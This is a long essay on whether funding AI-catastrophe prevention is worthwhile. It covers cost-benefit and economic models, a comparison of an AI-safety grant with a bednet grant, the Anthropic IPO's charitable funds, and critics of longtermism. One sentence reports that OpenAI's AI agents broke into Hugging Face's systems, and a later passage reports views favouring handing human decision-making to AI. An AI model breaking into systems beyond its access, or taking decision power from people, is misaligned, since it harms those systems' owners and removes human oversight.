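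The US government values a statistical life at $10 million, based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

A programme that cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation, given a population of 330 million. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $3.3 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

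Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a smaller figure with more cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. They judge that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then as follows:

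- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. This saves 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, whose share is worth $517 billion.

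The package passes even using the last figure. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make every benefit five times as large.

Most of the money, however, would go towards preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but there is no direct evidence that the spending would achieve it. The evidence on pandemics is much better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

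The dollar value put on a life is also disputed. US agencies base it mainly on studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), which draws on the economist Peter Dorman, says there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay before accepting such risks. If the true value of a life were lower, the package would still pass a cost-benefit test at values down to about $4.3 million on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, or about $900,000 with their preferred estimate of the risk reduction.

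A donor who cares equally about everyone has to apply a much stricter test than a government does. A programme that only just meets a government's threshold of $10 million per American life saved also protects everyone else, and the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States. The programme saves a life somewhere for about $400,000. That is a hundred times the cost of saving one with bednets, so the donor should turn the programme down even though an official can be right to fund it.

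### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They also think longtermism is a poor basis for policy in a democracy. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to achieve tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

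Shulman and Thornley expect the longtermist policy to reduce existential risk only slightly more than the ordinary one, because the most effective measures would pass the ordinary test anyway. Measures also overlap, so each removes less risk when others are already in place. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the second removes only another quarter of a point. The argument depends on returns falling steeply, which they support with examples, not measurements.

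Longtermism adds most to the case for things that do little for people alive now, such as a refuge from which a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want them to. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to give.

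The cost-benefit argument covers only part of AGI preparedness, because the value of a statistical life applies only to deaths. If humans would survive an AI takeover, as MacAskill expects, preventing one would have little value on this measure, although most people would pay a great deal to avoid losing control of their future. The same is true of preventing a bloodless coup. Work on space law and the welfare of digital minds would count for almost nothing. Someone who counts only present people therefore has a much stronger case for work against deadly AI than for the rest of AGI preparedness.

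Leaving out the long term also changes the ranking of catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war therefore ranks higher if the goal is to save people alive now than if it is to protect the long-run future.

### What the economic models show

Economists have tried to work out how much a whole society should pay for safety from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the experience of Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then models a single danger from AI that arrives after ten years. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1%, half of which nothing can remove. Each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the rest, so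 after spending G years' worth the risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

Jones's baseline assumes that a life is worth $10 million and that future generations count for nothing. On these assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years on reducing the risk from AI, which would lower that risk to 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions across ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

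These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. Lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 per person. Jones's equations appear to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If they included all ten years of costs, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

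The correction matters less for AI work than for the model, because the baseline assumes that safety spending achieves very little. In the baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 1/80,000 of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion averts at least 1/100 of AI catastrophes, which is at least 800 times as much. If the risk is 1%, spending pays for itself in American lives alone when $1 billion removes more than about 1/33,000 of the risk. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful". Whether it does depends on how much of the risk $1 billion would remove, and the break-even point lies between the two estimates.

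Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask instead how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in order to have AI that can do all economically valuable work. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. With one, it might grow by 30%, because slow human decisions no longer hold it back. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once. The planner is indifferent when

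acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without takeover ÷ welfare with a safe takeover)

Welfare is the value of all future consumption, discounted here at 3% a year. The answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in this model also determines how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
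| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. For any figure above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. If extinction is certain to come eventually, their planner accepts the AI only if humanity would first survive for at least 196 years.

The 0.28% acceptable risk also depends on how close people already are to that ceiling. The results in the table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life has no value in the model. They are therefore 99.5% of the way to the ceiling and have almost nothing to gain from faster growth. If they consumed only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. Jones notes that in his earlier work, relatively large risks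 could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This estimate assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year and that the payment removes the risk entirely. It shows that the stakes are large, but a funder also needs to know how much a real research programme would reduce the risk.

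It may seem odd that societies spend so little on safety if it is worth so much. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers one explanation. Suppose each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay. In a population of constant size, someone who cares just as much about their descendants multiplies it only by 1 − M, because their children can enjoy benefits that arrive after they die. The factor 1 − M remains because extinction would kill their descendants too.

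People who learn that extinction is more likely should therefore become more impatient. If they raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%, a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61% of what it would be worth today. Long-term investments then look less attractive, including those in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow that people may still support a measure if they believe it will bring the risk back down.

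That exception covers most of what AI safety work tries to do. The paradox also depends on the danger staying at the same level forever, an assumption that lowers the value of survival in Thorstad's models too. If most of the danger from AI falls within the next decade or two, people do not need much patience to want to prevent it. The paradox better explains why societies neglect slow work, such as building international institutions.

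### A $10 million grant

The comparison below is illustrative. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the calculation works, and a donor should replace them with estimates for a particular project. One grant of $10 million goes to bednets, at $4,000 per life saved. The other goes to research on preventing AI catastrophes, with these assumptions:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future is 5%.
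- Half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, and the other half would kill nobody.
- If the work goes well, $1 billion averts 0.1% of catastrophes, a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume. A $10 million grant then averts 0.001%.
- There is a 25% chance that the work backfires and adds as much risk as it would otherwise have removed. This halves its expected benefit.
- If humanity avoids extinction, a trillion more people will live in expectation. This is what a 1% chance of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, 10^14, comes to.

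The AI grant lowers the chance of extinction by 5% × 0.5 × 0.001% × 0.5, or one in eight million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 1,000 present lives in expectation.

| Who counts | Bednets | AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 2,500 lives | 1,000 lives |
| Present and future people | 2,500 lives | 126,000 lives |

Bednets do 2.5 times as much good as the AI grant if only present people count, but the grant does 50 times as much good as bednets if future people count too. The calculation leaves out any long-run effects of the children saved by bednets, as well as catastrophes that kill nobody, some of which might ruin the future. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour bednets more, since they mostly save young children. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse each ranking.

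| Input | Assumed | Present people only: AI grant wins if | Everyone counts: bednets win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 5% | Above 12.5% | Below 0.1% |
| Catastrophes averted by $1 billion | 0.1% | Above 0.25% | Below 0.002% |
| Share of catastrophes that kill everyone | 50% | Never | Below 1% |
| Chance that the work backfires | 25% | Never | Above 49.5% |
| Cost of saving a life with bednets | $4,000 | Above $10,000 | Below $79 |
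| Expected number of future lives | 1 trillion | Not counted | Below 12 billion |

Two inputs, the deadliness of catastrophes and the chance that the work backfires, can reverse the first ranking only if both change. If every catastrophe killed everyone and the work never backfired, the AI grant would save 4,000 people alive today.

Even if a donor counts future people, the AI grant may not beat bednets. Bednets come out ahead if the donor discounts future welfare at 1% a year. With Thorstad's constant 20% risk per century, the AI grant comes out ahead by only 2.5 to 1. A donor who has no idea whether the AI work is more likely to help or to backfire cannot fill in the fourth row.

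Published assumptions vary most widely on the share of catastrophes that money can avert. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1% per $1 billion, the AI grant saves 10,000 present lives and beats bednets even without counting future people. With the figure implied by Jones's baseline, about 0.001%, the grant saves the equivalent of fewer than 1,600 lives even when counting a trillion future people, so bednets do better whether or not future people are counted.

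## How the arguments have been received

A $10 million grant for AI safety achieves less if many other donors fund the same work. A funder therefore needs to know how widely the case for AI preparation has spread, even though its popularity does not show whether it is sound.

### Effective altruists widen their list of causes

In October 2025 MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, asked the movement to take on a new mission, making the transition to a society with AGI go well. AI safety had become a field of its own, and on university campuses its groups were often displacing effective altruist ones. Some people were content to let the older movement fade, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill suggested keeping the existing causes and adding about ten more, among them the character and rights of AI systems, coups that use AI, and space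 governance. He gave rough targets:

- At least 30% of what the movement teaches newcomers should cover causes other than AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health.
- About half of its online debate should concern the transition to AGI.
- About 15% of its members should work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more.
- At least half should have those causes in mind as a possible move within a few years.

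His main reason was that fields other than AI safety were neglected. Several fellowships train people for AI safety, and some employers offer technical researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares, but almost nothing prepares people for the other fields. He also thought the movement had run short of new ideas. He admitted that the new fields could not yet take on many people, and compared them with work on AI takeover in about 2014. Most people would have to follow other careers for now and be ready to switch.

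MacAskill conceded that someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely may find his two main reasons weak. He reported that several people with much higher estimates than his still agreed with him to some degree. He had chosen to talk to these people, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the movement as a whole thinks.

There are other signs of uptake. Earlier in 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AGI, and respondents to the small summit survey of February 2026 ranked concentration of human power first. Funding has changed more slowly than opinion, if MacAskill is right that little money goes to preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

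AI safety has moved away from the philosophy it grew out of. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the field through a list of events. Foundations and strategy fall from 67% of the events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. Researchers can now work in the field without having a view about future generations, so the field's growth is poor evidence that people have accepted longtermism.

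### What funders spend and what they expect

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animals, AI safety and effective altruism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, forecast much higher donations in 2026 than in 2025.

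The largest change could come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $380 billion in February. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money: a Public Benefit Fund that the company owns, shares that employees have pledged, and shares that Anthropic adds to match those pledges. TechCrunch estimated the total at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. The table shows the total at other share prices and adds the seven founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their shares.

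| Source of the money | At $83, the offer price | At $87.64, the close on November 23 | After an 80% fall from $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | $15 billion |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $21 billion | $4 billion |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | $49 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $136 billion | $144 billion | $29 billion |
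| Founders' pledge (not in the total) | $112 billion | $118 billion | $24 billion |

Little of this can reach charities soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic has not announced when its fund will start paying out. In its filing, the company calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

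No one knows how much of the money from Anthropic's employees will go to AI preparation, either. Pollard found charities for the global poor and for wild animals hoping for a share, and jefftk warned in December 2025 that the employees might want to fund different things than he would. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported disagreement over whether it would be good for so much money to go to organisations close to effective altruism.

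Even a small share of the $144 billion would change the field. If 1% went to AGI preparedness, that would be $1.44 billion, over four times AlgorithmWatch's figure for alignment. In the illustrative comparison of two $10 million grants, the AI grant beats bednets by 50 to 1 if future people count. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold rise in total spending on AI safety would reduce that ratio to 5 to 1. Bednets may become less neglected too, since Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

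The money also depends on how well the industry it is supposed to make safer does financially. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with their valuations. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

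In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked colleagues how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether the loss would matter, because safety funding might be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That would be reassuring if a crash meant slower progress, but not if share prices fell for another reason, such as a government taking over AI development, while the technology kept advancing.

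### Present injustice

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, attacks longtermism's method as well as its conclusions. In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, she argued that this method misses many of the injustices that liberation movements protest against. People often recognise an injustice only when they know the history of the institutions that produced it, and a theory that adds up wellbeing from no particular standpoint leaves this history out. Suppose two regions are equally poor, one after bad harvests and the other because a colonial government took its land. The sum of wellbeing is the same for both, although the second region has a claim to get its land back.

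This objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that longtermists care too little about people alive today. Longtermists could not answer it by caring more about the present, because someone could spend heavily on present-day wellbeing and still overlook injustice.

Longtermists can reply that they need not treat wellbeing as the only thing that matters. Greaves and MacAskill argue for a duty to help the future only where no serious moral constraint forbids it, and much of the work on AGI preparedness is about preventing domination by dictators or the owners of digital minds. Someone who accepts all of Crary's claims about history could fund that work without adopting utilitarianism.

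But her objection still applies to how funders choose among projects. A funder who ranks projects by lives saved will keep undervaluing the ones whose benefits are political, such as preventing a bloodless coup, and more precise estimates won't correct this.

Crary also doubts that language models will become agents, because she takes agency to involve stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. But models already carry out long programming and research tasks with little supervision, and the forecast of very fast progress depends only on their ability to do such work, whether or not they are agents in her sense.

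### False precision

Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the "problematic intellectual apparatus" around that claim. They argue that surveys asking researchers when human-level AI will arrive collect personal judgements, which are then used in calculations as if they were observed frequencies, like those from repeated coin tosses. They also say that when even a 1% chance is multiplied by a nearly endless line of future generations, the result outweighs any present concern.

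They add that the method favours dangers with short causal chains. In a longer chain, violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which might stop countries from cooperating, which might leave them unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say it gets less attention because it is much harder to model. They admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

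The longtermists' own models give a good deal of support to the charge of false precision, since Muñoz Morán's results vary enormously with assumptions that nobody can test. DiGiovanni draws a more radical conclusion than AlgorithmWatch from the same kind of ignorance.

Funders who gave up the numbers would still have to make the judgements behind them, however. A foundation that spends its whole budget on algorithmic discrimination has in effect decided how likely and how bad the alternatives are, and nobody can check that decision if it isn't written down. Explicit calculations also let critics make corrections, as when Thorstad used the longtermists' own mathematics to argue that a future full of danger is worth far less than they had assumed. The case based on present lives doesn't depend on a vast number of future generations, but it does require an estimate of how much risk the money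 removes, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

Loi and colleagues also accuse others of determinism, or treating AGI as something that will arrive whatever people decide. This charge fits some company executives better than MacAskill and Moorhouse, who consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not and discuss ways to slow it. The position paper quotes their remark about a "tempting plan" to align superintelligence and leave other problems to it as an example of optimism about AGI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse bring up the plan to argue that it is not enough. Still, people who constantly discuss how to prepare for AGI can easily stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a citizen might reasonably want that question settled first.

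### Whether longtermism serves the industry

Both critics think longtermism suits the companies that build AI. Crary traces longtermism to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped that technology would let people transcend the human condition. Bostrom belonged to one of their email lists and later turned some of their ideas into academic philosophy. Technology billionaires then praised and funded this work. Elon Musk called *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written", and has said that his own companies "are philanthropy". Crary argues that longtermism lets people present the race to build AGI as charity and treat its present harms as minor.

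Loi and colleagues argue that concern about superintelligence appeals to companies for commercial reasons. A company loses nothing this year by worrying about it, since profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Funding safety research also makes the company look responsible, whereas rules on discrimination, working conditions or energy use would cost it money now.

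An idea's origins and its admirers' motives give people a reason to look harder at the evidence, though they don't make the idea false. This applies particularly to evidence that comes from AI companies themselves, as in METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The political record of 2026 fits the charge only in part. Leading the Future, a campaign group that set out to discourage AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the group had gone a quarter without a new donation, and that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Curi (2026) reported the same trend in *AI safety money floods into political races*. People in the industry would probably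 not spend so much to defeat safety laws unless they expected those laws to cost them something.

However, part of the industry supports AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for them. The company may sincerely want safeguards, and it may also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. AlgorithmWatch could add that a law to prevent catastrophes, even one that some companies oppose, might do nothing about everyday harms.

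### Distrust of the movement

Some critics object to the people who would spend the money. In the September 2026 essay *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that billions more for effective altruism should worry everyone. Torres's main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who followed the movement's advice to earn a fortune and give it away, became one of its largest donors, and is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Torres sees the fraud as the natural product of a philosophy in which good consequences excuse dubious means. Torres also cites the movement's $18.5 million purchase of a grand house in Oxfordshire.

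A defender can say that nearly every moral tradition has had its frauds, and that a donor's crimes are not evidence about whether AI might escape control. The episode is relevant to how much unsupervised discretion a small group with shared beliefs should have over very large sums. A reader convinced by the case for AI preparation could take Torres seriously and give through an organisation with independent oversight.

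Williams objects to the movement's ties to AI companies and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. The Anthropic money makes this objection more pressing, because people whose charitable budgets grow with a company's share price will find it hard to recommend that the company stop. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. That removes one conflict of interest, but how much they can give away may still depend on the shares.

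Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who blogs as nescio13, criticises longtermism but not effective altruism's charity. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026), he compared the donations expected from the Anthropic windfall to winning a hand of whist on the *Titanic*. He also complained that a newspaper interviewer who spoke to MacAskill about the windfall never asked how far the movement had itself hastened the danger.

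Schliesser's alternative owes much to the scientist Michael Nielsen, who took down his popular online textbook on neural networks in November 2026 because he no longer wanted to help train people for this work. Nielsen thinks companies rely too much on making AI systems themselves safe. He points out that societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, inspections and institutions, not by making matches safe. He imagines all the technological dangers of the twentieth century, from hydrogen bombs to the hole in the ozone layer, arriving in 1901, with an equally difficult set in 1902 and another in 1903. Schliesser is slightly more hopeful, because governments did handle several of those dangers at once, but he doubts that today's leaders will build the institutions in time.

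This is very close to the compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and it leads to a similar emphasis on preparing society as a whole. Neither man bases that emphasis on the number of future lives. People who reject longtermism can therefore still support AGI preparedness, although they would probably put more of the money into public institutions and less into research at or near AI companies.

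### Press and politics

In September 2026 a public argument over AI and extinction brought these ideas to a much larger audience. *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, an article on the American news site Talking Points Memo, called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". Rationalism here means a community devoted to improving human reasoning, many of whose members fear AI. The writer hesitated over the warnings about AI because so many of the people giving them came from these circles, but cautioned readers not to conclude from the absurdity of the ideas that AI is safe.

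If a hundred people warn of a danger and all of them learned about it from the same few books, their agreement counts for little more than one person's opinion. The warning then needs support from other evidence, such as what AI systems do in tests.

Officials in the Trump administration were less restrained. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026) argues in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI. The movement's demographics make it an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and their average age was 32.

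Those figures could help explain which dangers the movement notices, because people tend to think of problems they and their friends already discuss. They are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat, replied in October that critics were judging effective altruism by its loudest minority. Many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, also credits donations through GiveWell with saving about 340,000 lives. This defends the movement well but does not support the claim about AI, and may even weaken it by suggesting that insiders are less convinced than outsiders suppose.

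On November 25, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

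Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

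The distinction is sound in simple cases but gets harder to apply as the tasks grow. An AI that drafts a budget, forecasts its effects and advises every legislator may have made most of the decisions, even though it has only completed tasks. The report is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, since employees can hold views that their company does not act on. It matters more as a sign that Hendrycks's AI Frontiers essay was about a current disagreement, and some people on one side will soon have a great deal of money to give away.

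### What the public thinks

Attacks on the arguments did not ease public worry. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This shows that the worry now extends far beyond effective altruism, but respondents had no special knowledge of the risk. They also gave up nothing by agreeing that it exists, and the poll does not show how much of a health or pensions budget they would sacrifice to reduce it.

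People's views about extinction depend heavily on how they picture the long-term future. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put Parfit's comparison of three outcomes to 2,507 students and members of the public in Britain and the United States. Most thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter of an American sample thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was the bigger loss. The share rose to about half among people told to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters among those told that survivors would go on to build an extremely good future.

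Parfit was therefore right that most people would at first disagree with him. The change under prompting suggests that many of them had been thinking about the immediate deaths, rather than having considered the value of future generations and rejected it. It does not prove that the prompted answer is correct, because a description of a wonderful future could also sway people unfairly. The answers fit MacAskill's model in one respect, since people thought extinction was worse when the future it destroyed was better.

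Many critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them considerably more throughout.

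The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, in which each person has a fixed capacity for worry. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure budgets. A foundation that gives a dollar to alignment research cannot give the same dollar to a study of biased hiring software, so Loi and colleagues' complaint about funding could be true even if the public can worry about both problems.

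Public figures who argue about extinction disagree mostly about what will happen, and less about what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs. The contradictions came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

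Podcast guests are not typical of the public, and the models had to infer about 42% of the speakers' value judgements because the speakers left them unstated. People who agree that extinction is unacceptable can also disagree about how much anyone should sacrifice to make it slightly less likely, and this is what divides Greaves and MacAskill from many of their critics. For the narrower dispute about whether AI is dangerous, the finding suggests that better evidence about AI systems would change more minds than another argument about the value of the far future.
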